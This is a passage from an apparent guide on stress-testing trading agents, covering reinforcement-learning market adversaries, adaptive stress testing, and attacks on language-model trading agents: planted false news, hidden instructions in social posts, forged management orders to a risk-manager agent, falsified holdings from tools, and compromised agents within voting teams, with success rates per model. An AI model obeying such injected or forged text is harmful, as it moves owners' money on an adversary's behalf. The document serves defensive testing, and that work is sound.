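With A = 140, κ = 40 and γ = 40, one trade raises the rate from 140 to 180. If no other trade follows, each later step closes a fifth of the gap to 140, so the rate falls to 172, then to about 166. The price also moves by ξ against the market maker after each trade. If ξ is 1 and the market maker sells one unit at 0.667 above the price, the price then rises by 1 and the sale looks like a loss of 0.333. The best quotes therefore move away from the price by ξ, to 1/k − b + ξ for buying and 1/k + b + ξ for selling. With ξ = 0, these are the quotes derived from f above.

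Yang and Xu compared four kinds of training. The first uses the fixed market, and the second uses random markets. The third uses a version of the 2020 adversary that chooses b, A and k once per session instead of at every step. In the fourth, their new method, the adversary also controls κ, γ and ξ, and the market maker has an LSTM memory network that reads the last 40 observations in order.

They tested the agents in 19 markets with five random seeds. Their main measure was the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10%, the average profit in the worst 10% of runs. The table shows six of the markets.

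| Market | Drift | Fixed | Random | Earlier adversary | New method |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0 | 3.9 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Rising price only | 5 | −1.6 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 15.2 |
| Falling price only | −5 | 9.0 | 15.2 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Strongly clustered orders | 0 | 7.9 | 15.4 | 14.9 | 24.3 |
| Extreme combination, few orders | 5 | −4.9 | −1.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Extreme combination, many orders | −5 | 13.8 | 21.9 | 18.6 | 26.4 |

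In the fifth market, each step up in training brings a clear gain, but the earlier adversary beat random training in only 9 of the 19 markets. Yang and Xu attribute its defeats to clustered orders, fast trading combined with strong drift, and unusual levels of liquidity.

Their full results suggest a simpler explanation. Random training won in all five markets with a falling price and lost in all six with a rising one. In the eight markets without drift, neither method led by more than 1.2. The randomly trained agents ended the standard session about 1.5 units short on average, meaning they had sold more than they bought, while those trained against the earlier adversary ended about 0.5 short. Short traders gain when the price falls, so the randomly trained agents made an average profit of 27.3 in the falling market, compared with 20.9 in the standard one and 15.3 in the rising one.

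Much of the apparent robustness in the fifth market therefore comes from a smaller short position. When the price drifts up by 5, an agent that is short 1.5 units loses about 7.5, and one that is short 0.5 units loses about 2.5. That difference of 5 accounts for most of the 5.9 gap between the two scores. Testing each rising market alongside an otherwise identical falling one would have exposed the short bias immediately.

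### How much does the memory explain?

The new method had a higher CVaR than the earlier adversary in all 19 markets, which Yang and Xu attribute to the memory network. Memory could well help when orders cluster, because recent changes in the agent's inventory show whether a burst of trading is building or fading.

But the new method changed both the network and the adversary's powers, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Testing two more agents would separate the effects, one with the memory and the old adversary, and one with the new adversary and no memory. The new method also scored higher in the standard market, 14.6 against 8.2, even though that market has no clusters, price impact or drift for a memory to detect. Some of the gain probably comes from learning ordinary market making better.

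Yang and Xu's four kinds of agent still had plenty to learn. They earned between 15 and 27 a session in the standard market, where two constant quotes of 0.667 should earn close to 69 and fixed-trained agents in the 2020 and 2023 studies earned about 67. Yang and Xu trained their agents for 800,000 steps, while Spooner and Savani trained theirs for a million sessions, or roughly 100 million steps. Comparing the robustness of half-trained agents may mostly show which one learns faster, so a tester should first check that the victim does well in an ordinary market.

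### An adversary that changes the economy

The adversaries described so far choose numbers in a formula. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the adversary change the economic indicators given to a generative market model. The model is trained on historical prices and 46 US indicators, such as interest rates, and generates prices and volumes that match the indicators it is given.

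During training, the adversary shifts the indicators within a limit set by the parameter ε and learns which shifts reduce the trading agent's future reward the most. The trading agent doesn't see the shifts, so it has to infer the state of the market from prices, with help from a separate network that estimates a range of likely returns. Each side trains against an average of the other's past policies, which keeps it from adapting only to the latest one.

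The researchers trained agents on nine exchange-traded funds and held out 2021–2024 for testing. Each day, an agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out. The version without an adversary shifts the indicators at random, so comparing it with the full version shows what the adversary's choices add. In the table, return is annual, drawdown is the largest fall from a peak, and "best rival" is the best of nine other methods for that fund and measure.

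| Fund | Return: full method | Return: no adversary | Return: best rival | Drawdown: full method | Drawdown: no adversary | Drawdown: best rival |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Industrial metals | 26.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% | 11.0% | 24.2% | 11.9% |
| Gold | 9.0% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| Natural gas | 29.1% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 42.9% |
| Large US firms | 12.3% | 7.2% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 13.3% |
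| Nasdaq-100 | 19.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% | 24.7% | 28.5% | 30.7% |
| Small US firms | 17.3% | 15.3% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 27.6% | 19.6% |
| Commodity basket | 15.3% | 12.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| Japanese yen | 15.1% | 13.2% | 13.8% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| British pound | 5.1% | – | 5.0% | 7.6% | – | 8.0% |

The two gaps are deliberate because the published results for the pound without an adversary are identical to an unrelated rival's on all three measures, which looks like a copying error. Across the other eight funds, the adversary raised the average annual return from 13.2% to 17.9%, and it reduced the drawdown on each fund.

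Rivals earned more on gold and the commodity basket, and they had smaller drawdowns on gold, natural gas, small US firms and the yen. A small drawdown is not always a sign of skill. On gold, the rival with a drawdown of 2.8% earned only 1.4% a year, so it limited its losses largely by giving up gains. That rival faced an adversary that disturbed the agent's observations directly, without a generator to keep them realistic. Xia and colleagues think this made the rival too cautious.

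They also report statistical tests across the nine funds, but some don't match the results. The drawdown comparison with that same rival has a p-value of 0.00195, the smallest the test can produce with nine pairs. That value requires the full method to win on every fund, and it did not win on gold. The nine funds also aren't independent trials, because the three US share funds tend to rise and fall together.

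For a tester, the main limitation is that the agents were tested on historical prices from 2021 to 2024, a period that wasn't chosen to hurt them. The results are good evidence of ordinary performance after a change in the market, but they don't show how the agents would handle a new attack. To measure robustness against economic shifts, the tester would freeze the finished agent, train a new adversary to shift the indicators against it, and record how much more the agent loses than under random shifts of the same size.

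### Searching for likely failures

An adversary trained only to minimise the agent's profit may create implausible markets. One remedy is to restrict it to a list of scenarios. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) starts with 256 scenarios drawn from two models of order flow. During training, the simulator more often picks scenarios in which the market maker has earned little, and it periodically replaces the easiest ones with new draws. It caps each scenario's chance of selection at 5%, so at least 20 can always be selected. In two stress tests, this method produced profits that were higher on average and steadier than those from uniform sampling with the same amount of training.

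Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, which is more useful than finding just any failure because an adversary can almost always cause one. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driving system could prevent the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) started from this observation in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and developed the method for software that warns pilots of collisions.

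The method needs a model of how probable each disturbance x is in each state s of the simulation. It then searches for the sequence of disturbances that maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

among all sequences that end in failure. A reinforcement-learning adversary can do the search with a reward in three parts:

- At each ordinary step, it receives log p(x | s), so unlikely disturbances cost more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.
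- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without failure, it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed, such as the number of feet between two aircraft.

For a trading agent, failure could mean losing more than $10,000 in a day, so a run that ends with a $7,000 loss falls $3,000 short of failure. The penalty for ending without a failure has to be large enough that an unlikely failure always scores better for the adversary than no failure.

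To see what the likelihood term does, suppose that the price change each minute follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one cent, and that the agent fails if the price falls by six cents within nine minutes. Compared with a flat price, a single drop of six cents lowers the log-likelihood by 6²/2 = 18, while nine drops of two-thirds of a cent lower it by only 9 × (2/3)²/2 = 2. Under this model, the slow slide is about nine million (e¹⁶) times as likely, so the search finds it first. If the developers then teach the agent to sell early in a slide, the search moves on to the next most likely failure.

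The search's result depends heavily on the probability model. A model that reproduced the extreme returns of real markets would make the sudden drop much more probable. The state also has to include recent volatility, or the search will treat a turbulent hour as nearly impossible.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons to look for the most likely failure. It shows developers a weakness they can fix, and no other failure is more likely. The second reason limits the probability of any single failure path, but not the total probability of failure. A million different failure paths, each with a probability of one in a hundred million, add up to a 1% chance of failure. Koren and colleagues also warn that the search can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

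Lee and colleagues also found a way to attack simulators that hide their internal state. The adversary chooses the random number generator's seed at each step, and the simulator turns that seed into a disturbance. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure. This would suit a simulated exchange with a hundred trading programs, because the tester wouldn't have to write an interface for controlling each one.

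Lee and colleagues extended the method to run two systems side by side and search for likely situations in which the new one fails and a baseline does not. They used it to compare a prototype collision-warning system with the one already in service. A trading firm could compare an updated agent with last month's version, or with a simple rule such as constant quotes. This also helps to separate brittle policies from hard markets, because the search excludes markets in which both agents fail.

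### Why the limits decide the result

The result of any search depends on what the adversary is allowed to do. In the one-step example, the balanced quotes are a good choice when b can reach 0.5 in either direction. If b can reach only 0.01, equal quotes earn at least 68.6 and the balanced quotes still earn 68.3, so equal quotes are better even in their worst case.

The full game gives the adversary much more freedom. Without drift, the price change over a session has a standard deviation of 2, so a drift of 5 moves the price by 2.5 standard deviations. A move at least that large, in either direction, happens by chance in about one session in 80. The strategic adversary can apply this drift in every session and reverse its direction whenever the market maker's inventory changes sign. An agent that survives this is probably safe from milder trends, but an owner who expects moves this large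 three times a year may still find an agent that fails good enough.

Separate limits on each number can also allow combinations that rarely occur. In real markets, sharp falls often coincide with a lack of buyers and less often with unusually plentiful orders on both sides, but an adversary with separate limits may use either combination. The tester can estimate from past data which conditions occur together and restrict the adversary to those, but this risks excluding a future crisis that doesn't resemble past ones.

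No single set of limits is correct, so repeating the search with several is more informative. For example, the tester can allow drifts of up to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and record the agent's loss at each limit. A loss that grows steadily is easier to manage than one that stays small up to 3 and then jumps, because the owner can watch for the early, smaller losses and reduce the position in time.

Anything the adversary cannot change remains untested. All three studies based on the 2020 game kept price volatility at 2, so they would not reveal a market maker that fails when volatility doubles.

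## Testing trading agents built on language models

The attacks described so far change numbers, such as a price, a queue of orders or a rate of drift. An agent built on a language model also reads text, so an adversary can feed it claims and instructions. The model receives its owner's instructions, the day's news and the replies from its tools as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to follow and which to treat only as information. The adversary doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, and can sometimes carry out the attack with just an account on a site that the agent reads.

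A tester can attack such an agent at four points, each of which requires different access:

- An adversary who can publish online can plant false news where the agent will find it.
- The same adversary can hide instructions to the model inside an ordinary-looking post. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.
- An adversary who controls a tool or a stored file can falsify prices, or the agent's record of what it owns.
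- An insider or intruder can rewrite the instructions of one component. Many trading systems consist of several language-model agents with different jobs, so one compromised agent can mislead the rest.

### A quarter of trading with one corrupted role

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked a system modelled on a trading firm. Its four analyst agents read prices, company accounts, news and social media. Two researchers then argue for and against buying, a trader proposes an action, and a risk manager makes the final decision.

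On each of the 61 trading days from January to March 2026, the system chose whether to buy, sell or hold each of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and bitcoin, which made 305 decisions per test. The period began after the models' training data ended, so a model could not do well by remembering the prices.

The researchers corrupted one role at a time. They replaced a tenth of the news analyst's articles with invented ones and added hidden instructions to a tenth of the social-media analyst's posts. They replaced one researcher agent with a persuader that argued the adversary's side regardless of the evidence. They reversed the trader's objective, so that a case for buying became a reason to sell. Finally, they added a forged order from senior management to the start of the risk manager's input.

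They scored each attack by its attack success rate:

ASR = (decisions that the attack moves to the target) / (decisions not already at the target).

Without any attack, the system decided to buy 122 times, hold 103 times and sell 80 times. An adversary who wants it to buy therefore has 183 decisions to change. False news turned 35 of them into buys, a success rate of 19.1%. Dividing by all 305 decisions instead gives 11.5%. Counting the 122 decisions that were already buys as successes, as Nehemya and colleagues did with forecasts, could raise the rate to as much as 51%.

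| Corrupted role | Attack | Target: buy | Target: sell | Average |
|:---|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| News analyst | False articles | 19.1% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| Social-media analyst | Hidden instructions | 24.0% | 29.8% | 26.9% |
| Researcher | One-sided persuader | 53.3% | 41.9% | 47.6% |
| Trader | Reversed objective | 13.8% | 18.0% | 15.9% |
| Risk manager | Forged order | 98.9% | 95.5% | 97.2% |

The trader's rates cover fewer decisions (80 and 122) because the target was the opposite of the undisturbed decision, and holding has no opposite.

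Small differences in this table mean little. Na and colleagues reran their tests three times on 50 of the decisions, and the rates for corrupted roles had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between runs. The rates for false news and hidden instructions are therefore hard to distinguish, but the risk manager's 97% is far above the other rates.

That figure doesn't show that the risk manager's job itself is the weak point, because the attack also used access to the agent's input and an explicit override, and no later step could correct the risk manager's final decision. A tester could separate these causes by giving another role the final decision and repeating the attack.

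Results also varied widely between assets. False news made the system buy Microsoft in 12 of 22 possible cases, but Tesla in only 3 of 61. The undisturbed system never bought Tesla during the quarter, so the attack had to overcome a stronger leaning against buying it. Tesla accounts for a third of the decisions behind the 19.1%, and a different choice of shares could easily have given a much higher or lower rate. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* reports that the same five attacks also exposed weaknesses in every role on six technology stocks.

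### How much can one false story do?

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports much higher success rates against a simpler agent. The agent makes a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which reads market data and news and returns an order. Wang and Saxena tested 25 invented news items on 15 US stocks, ten times each, and the agent's decision changed in 62% of the 3,750 runs. Items that asserted a concrete event were the most effective, at 79%, and two stories about sudden executive scandals changed the decision for every stock in every run.

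On three stocks, a false story succeeded every time, even among 240 other headlines. By contrast, Na and colleagues' false articles succeeded in only 31% of cases when the target decision was to buy, even when they made up 80% of the articles supplied.

Several differences help explain this gap. Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or the number of shares as a success, whether or not the adversary wanted it. In another 990 runs with invented events, 543 decisions changed, 474 of them to the intended action (48% of all runs). Their 240 headlines were also general market commentary recycled from 12 items, and none contradicted the false story.

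The two sets of false articles differed in quality too. Na and colleagues replaced the text of each article but kept its original sentiment score, so a very positive article could have a score that was only mildly positive. This mismatch may have weakened the attack.

The structure of the attacked system probably matters most. Na and colleagues also tested a single agent, and attacks meant to make it buy succeeded 70% of the time on average. Against teams of three analysts using the same model, the average was between 29% and 48%.

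Even against one agent, the attack's success depended on what the agent had planned to do. A fake panel of technical indicators changed the decision in 91% of runs when the agent had planned no trade, but in only 12% when it had planned to buy. The panel could give the agent a reason to trade when it had none, but it rarely reversed a purchase that the real indicators supported.

Cautious settings gave similarly uneven protection. In a test on five stocks, switching the agent from aggressive to conservative trading lowered the attack's average success rate from 70% to 28%. Under the conservative setting, the rate was zero on the three stocks where the agent had planned no trade, but 70% on each of the two it had planned to buy. For Tesla, one of those two, the rate was only 50% under the aggressive setting. A tester who attacks a cautious agent only when it plans no trade could therefore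 wrongly conclude that it is robust.

Wording also mattered. When Wang and Saxena removed the named source or the urgent phrasing from one story that had always worked, its success rate dropped to zero, although the claim was the same. They ran each version five times on a single stock, so the result is evidence that wording can matter, but weak evidence of how much it usually does. Stories that named a different company changed the agent's decision only 7% of the time.

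Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) attacked a trading system that combined a neural network's price forecast with a language model's interpretation of the news. As Wang and Saxena describe the study, the researchers altered one day of headlines in ways a human reader would not notice, by swapping letters for lookalikes and adding hidden text. They tested nine language models in the system, and in the worst case the attack lowered the annual return by 17.7 percentage points. A program that converts lookalike letters and strips hidden text should stop much of this attack, but it would not catch a false sentence written in ordinary characters.

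### Stories that improve with feedback

An adversary can also learn which stories mislead an agent. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes small edits to real news, such as changing a figure, cause or time period. One automatic check tests whether the edited article stays close to the original, and another measures how easily a reader could spot it as false. Together, these checks limit the edits much as ε limits changes to numerical data.

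If an article fails, the published procedure rewrites it in a different style and then checks only whether the new version looks false. The new version may therefore differ more from the original than the first check would allow.

After each round, the program favours the kinds of edit that have changed decisions before. It picks edit type s with probability

P(s) = w_s / Σw, where w_s = 1 + αh_s.

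Here h_s is the number of decisions that type s has changed so far, and α sets how much past success counts. With eight types and α = 1, each type starts with a 12.5% chance. If one type then changes three decisions and the others change none, its chance rises to 4/11, or about 36%.

The victim traded bitcoin on 60 days in March and April 2023. The full program changed 16 of the victim's 60 decisions (26.67%). Without feedback it changed 13, as many as AutoRedTeamer, the best general-purpose attack program in the comparison. A difference of three decisions is thin evidence that the feedback helps. A recent model's training data may also include 2023 prices, a problem that Na and colleagues avoided.

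Besides publishing false news, this adversary added text to the agent's own instructions to encourage a bias such as overconfidence, which an outsider could not normally do. When Liu and colleagues left out the added text, the adversary still changed 14 decisions, so most of the effect came from the news.

The adversary's false items also made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, a far larger share than in Na and colleagues' main test. When the researchers gave the agent a summary of recent price history and of similar past periods, the share of false items fell to 42% and the number of changed decisions fell to 11.

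Liu and colleagues' 27% measures something different from Na and colleagues' 27% for hidden instructions. Liu and colleagues count any changed decision as a success and divide by all 60, so an attack meant to make the agent buy counts as a success even if it makes the agent sell.

### Instructions hidden in text

The studies have conflicting results on whether hidden instructions are more dangerous than false news. Wang and Saxena also tested instructions that told the agent to abandon its trading rules, and these changed only 14% of decisions, compared with 62% for false news. A quarter of the instructions concerned tools that this agent didn't have, but excluding them raises the rate only to 16%. In Na and colleagues' test, hidden instructions worked at least as well as false articles.

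The content of the instructions may explain the disagreement. Wang and Saxena mostly tried to make the agent abandon its task. Na and colleagues told the social-media analyst how to do its task, including which evidence to stress and which conclusion to favor. The analyst could comply and still produce a report that looked normal to the other agents. A tester who tries only crude orders to ignore the rules will miss this kind of attack.

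### False records and false tools

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) extended the attacks to the agent's tools and records. It tested two types of agent, each starting with $5,000 and trading about 100 Nasdaq stocks on replayed October prices. The adaptive agent chooses its own tools and steps, while the procedural agent follows a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. The table shows each agent's return over the month.

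| Attack | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, attacked | Procedural, clean | Procedural, attacked |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False news | 11.59% | 5.26% | – | 5.83% |
| Rewritten instructions | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Invented trades in stored records | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| False report of current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

Yan and colleagues call the second attack prompt injection, but they rewrote the agent's own instructions to reverse signals about the market's direction. The adaptive agent then made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had nearly all its money in one stock. Rewriting an agent's instructions requires much more access than hiding an instruction in a post, so these results are not comparable with the rates in the previous section.

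The 61% loss occurred because the altered program reported the same positive number of shares every time the procedural agent checked its holdings. Suppose the agent owns 10 shares and the program always reports 10. The agent sells its 10 shares, but the program still reports 10, so the agent sells 10 more. After five sales it owes 40 shares, because this agent was allowed to sell shares it didn't own. If the price then rises by $5, the agent loses $200, and it continues to sell.

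For the adaptive agent, the program always reported zero holdings of the chosen stock, so the agent kept buying it and earned more than usual because the price rose. The records of actual trades were correct throughout. Comparing them with the reported holdings before each order would have revealed both faults on the first day.

Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural agents resist false news better but suffer more from false records. Their results support this only weakly. The two agents received opposite falsehoods about their holdings, so the difference in losses may come from the falsehoods rather than the agents' designs. The false-news comparison has no run in which the procedural agent reads genuine news. That agent's 5.83% return under attack is also well above the clean returns of about 1% in the other tests, so the effect of the false news is unclear.

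In a separate test, the researchers put a false tool server between the adaptive agent and its data. On the first day, the server reported that Microsoft and Apple had fallen by about 60%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on them. The next day, the server reported a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day, the agent's reasoning still listed nine Apple shares that it no longer owned, and the agent made no trades. The adversary had not planted that error, and a tester who stopped the run after the second day would have missed it.

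### When a majority vote protects

Letting several agents vote is an obvious safeguard when one of them may be compromised. Na and colleagues tested this with three analysts, covering prices, news and social media, whose opinions were combined in four ways. They corrupted one analyst at a time, giving the news analyst false articles, the social-media analyst hidden instructions and the price analyst a fixed aim. The table shows success rates for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

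| How the analysts combine | News: buy | News: sell | Social: buy | Social: sell | Prices: buy | Prices: sell |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 44.2% | 0.7% | 51.2% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Revise after reading each other's reports | 14.2% | 1.7% | 28.1% | 4.1% | 45.1% | 7.4% |
| Pass reports along a chain | 41.6% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 10.5% | 57.8% | 24.0% |
| Report to one deciding agent | 23.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% | 21.0% | 61.6% | 55.7% |

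Voting nearly always stopped attacks meant to make the team sell, but it did worse than any other method against false news meant to make the team buy. This is because of how the honest analysts vote. Suppose the price analyst votes to buy and the other two vote to hold, so the team holds. If false news changes the news analyst's vote to buy, two of the three votes are now to buy, and the team buys. If both honest analysts had voted to hold, the attack would have failed.

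With GPT-4.1, at least one honest analyst already voted to buy on 44.6% of the days open to attack, which is almost the same as the success rate of false news. Honest votes to sell were presumably much rarer, since the undisturbed team chose to sell only once in 305 decisions. Voting therefore protects the team only while the compromised agents are a minority and the honest ones agree. When the researchers corrupted two of the three channels, the success rate for buying rose to 68.7% for both news and social media. It rose only from 9.5% to 12.9% for the attack on the price analyst, because a compromised agent also has to cast the vote the adversary wants.

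The choice of model can reverse the ranking of the four methods. With Alibaba's Qwen3, voting was the safest against false news meant to make the agent buy. The attack succeeded 43.4% of the time against voting and 66.7% to 85.4% of the time against the other methods. These rates are less certain because Qwen3's decision on most days was already to buy, which left between 45 and 106 decisions open to attack.

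Na and colleagues tried to summarize the pattern in a score. A team that votes gets 0, and any other team gets 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of extra stages a corrupted report passes through before the decision. The single deciding agent therefore scores 1, the chain 1/2 and the revising team 1/3. When results were averaged for each of the four methods, the score correlated with the success rate at 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen3. But each correlation is based on only four points, and the researchers devised the score after seeing the results. Across 240 individual results, the rank correlation was just 0.18, which is too weak to use for choosing a design.

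Wang and Saxena's tests on eight stocks also contradict the score. Attacks succeeded in 9.5% of runs against their safest design, a team whose analysts reported to one central trader, compared with 31% against a chain of agents and 83.5% against a debate. Their analysts read the same corrupted news, so debate may have repeated the false story. Na and colleagues, by contrast, corrupted only one analyst's source. A tester should therefore attack the team as its owner built it, including any news source that several agents share.

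### Agents that pass by doing little

Any attack aimed at buying or selling has a success rate of zero against an agent that never trades. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem when they altered prices instead of text. They gave 12 models four versions of cryptocurrency prices: the original, one with random noise, one with false breakouts and altered trends, and one with false signals aimed at common indicators such as MACD. Their score, from 0 to 100, combined return, risk-adjusted return, the share of winning trades and the largest fall in value.

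Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34.3 on every version. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these models traded very little or bought once and held. Their scores were steady because they responded little to the signals, so the test provides little evidence of how well they would trade under attack.

Google's Gemma3-27B was more active. It had the highest score on the original prices, 62.7, but dropped to 34.2 with random noise. It scored 55.2 with false signals, so the signals designed to mislead it did less harm than noise. Over half the models scored higher with the false signals than with the original prices. One explanation is that every model received the same false signals, whereas a gradient attack searches for signals that mislead a particular model. Each model also had only one run on six tasks, so chance may account for some of the differences.

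The voting team may also seem more resistant to selling attacks than it is, partly because it rarely trades. With GPT-4.1, it chose to hold in 293 of 305 decisions made without an attack. A tester can show this by reporting, next to every attack success rate, how often the victim trades when it is not under attack.

### Do newer models resist better?

Wang and Saxena ran five of their strongest attacks on three OpenAI models, using five stocks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% for GPT-4o-mini to 44% for the larger GPT-4o, but was 45% for GPT-5, a later model that reasons before it answers. Invented facts misled GPT-5 less often than GPT-4o (43% against 93%), but a fake indicator panel misled it more often (60% against 0%). A firm that upgrades its model may therefore become less vulnerable to one attack but more vulnerable to another.

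How a tester presents the false item can also make a model look safer than it is. In most of their tests, Wang and Saxena put it at the end of the news, labeled as adversarial. They then tested 12 invented events on three stocks, presenting each event once with the label and once as an ordinary headline at the start of the news.

| Model | With label | As an ordinary headline |
|:---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
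| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune when the item was labelled. A real adversary would not add a label, so the right-hand column is the better guide. The item's position also changed, so the label may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5 faced only labelled items, so its 45% may well be too low.

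These studies also tested models that are not in the table. The team tests included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, and TraderBench, which altered only prices, included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. The results from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 give no reason to assume that the newer models are safe, and the tests are cheap to repeat. Wang and Saxena put the cost of one decision by GPT-4o-mini at about a twentieth of a cent.

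### Losses outside the laboratory

False news moved markets before language models could trade. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, lost $136 billion in market value within three minutes.

One of the two losses that Na and colleagues cite for agents built on language models is incident 1003 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. On 18 March 2025, fraudulent prompts sent through the dashboard of AIXBT, a crypto bot, allegedly led a trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet. The news site The Block put the loss at $100,000 and reported that a hacker had gained unauthorized access to the dashboard. The attack most resembles the tests in which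 an intruder compromises a component, since the hacker didn't need to fool the agent with false news.

The other loss appears to have been a plain error. An OpenAI employee's agent "accidentally" sent $442,000 to someone begging for money, according to a Cointelegraph headline cited by Na and colleagues, who attribute the loss to an action that no safeguard checked.

In both cases the money left through a transfer, not a bad trade. A success rate based on buying, selling and holding would have missed both. If an agent can move money, the tester also needs a probe that counts any payment to an address the owner has not approved.

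## Deciding whether a probe succeeded

The tests described so far measured success in changed decisions, lost profit, lower reward or lost games. A tester who picks among such measures after seeing the results can make almost any attack look successful. If an attack does nothing and the tester checks 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The tester should therefore write down the criteria before the run:

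- The victim's decisions changed.
- The victim lost money.
- It lost more than it would have lost to a random trader, or to random noise, of the same size.
- The adversary stayed within its budget.
- The effect appears again on random seeds and dates that the tester did not use to train or choose the adversary.
- The effect does not depend on a fault in the simulator.

An attack that meets only some of these criteria can still be informative. If the victim's decisions change but it loses no money, the policy is sensitive to the attack, though perhaps harmlessly. If the victim loses money without changing its decisions, the adversary has probably moved the prices the victim trades at.

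New dates matter as well as new seeds, because a new seed changes the randomness but not the market data. For example, Na and colleagues used the same ten trading dates each time they repeated their tests on language-model teams. They point out that the repeats therefore measure noise in the system, not how the results vary between periods.

### Matching the control

A random trader is a fair control only if it trades about as much as the adversary. If both are limited to 60 messages a minute but the adversary sends 55 and the random trader sends 20, part of the difference in damage comes from trading volume. The tester can avoid this by copying the number, size and timing of the adversary's orders and randomizing only their direction and price.

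A stricter control replays orders that the adversary sent on a different simulated day. These orders have realistic sizes and timing, but they can't respond to the victim's current actions. If they do as much damage as the live adversary, the adversary has found a fixed pattern that works regardless of what the victim does.

For altered data, the control is noise that moves each number by the same amount as the attack does, but in a random direction. For false news, the control is an equal number of invented stories that give no reason to trade. Some published attacks would fail this criterion. In the TraderBench tests, for example, random noise hurt Gemma3-27B's performance more than signals designed to mislead it did.

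### Pairing the runs

A trading agent's profit varies from day to day for reasons unrelated to the attack. Paired runs remove much of this variation. The tester runs the same simulated day twice, with the same news and random events, but includes the attack in only one run. The difference in profit is the attack's effect on that day.

Even with the same random seed, runs with and without the adversary can diverge for reasons unrelated to trading. If all the background traders draw random numbers from one shared list, and the adversary's first order causes one trader to draw an extra number, the numbers every later trader gets will change. Giving each trader its own list limits the problem. As a check, the tester can compare an undisturbed run with one in which the adversary is present but never trades. The victim's profit should be identical in both.

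Agents built on language models are harder to pair because the same prompt can produce different answers, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The tester should therefore also compare two undisturbed runs. If 4% of the decisions that differed from the adversary's target in the first run match it in the second, an attack that does nothing will have a measured success rate of 4%.

Pairing helps only if the analysis uses it. Ataiefard and Hemmati paired their simulated days, but tested only whether the rewards with and without the adversary came from the same distribution. The distributions clearly differed, but such a test doesn't show how much the attack reduced the reward on a given day, or whether it did harm on most days or only a few.

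### An invented example with a confidence interval

Suppose a tester simulates each of 400 days three times. In this invented example, the victim earns a mean profit of 100 when undisturbed, 88 beside a matched random trader and 70 beside the adversary. The random trader and the adversary each spend 10.

The attack lowers profit by 30, but 12 of that comes from extra trading of any kind. The adversary's choices account for the other 18, or 1.8 per unit spent. The full 30 is the relevant figure for an owner who wants to know how much they could lose to a hostile rival. The 18 better measures brittleness because it depends on knowing how to provoke this victim.

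To see how certain the 18 is, the tester subtracts the profit beside the adversary from the profit beside the random trader on each day. If these differences have a standard deviation of 60, the 95% confidence interval for their mean is

18 ± 1.96 × 60/√400 = 18 ± 5.9,

or about 12 to 24. Per unit spent, that is 1.2 to 2.4.

Without pairing, the result would be inconclusive. If daily profit has a standard deviation of 150 in each condition, the interval for the difference between two separate groups of 400 days is

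18 ± 1.96 × 150 × √(2/400) = 18 ± 20.8,

which includes zero. To match the precision of the 400 paired days, the tester would need 5,000 separate days in each group.

If the tester had required an extra loss of at least 10, the attack succeeds because the whole interval lies above 10. If the requirement had been 15, the result would be undecided and the tester would need more days. Several findings could still overturn the verdict:

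- On new dates, the interval includes zero.
- A random trader that matches the adversary's volume more closely costs the victim 28 instead of 12.
- The effect disappears in a second kind of simulator.
- The adversary ends the day with shares that it could sell only at a further loss of 20. It has then really spent 30, which may exceed its budget, and the damage per unit falls to 0.6.

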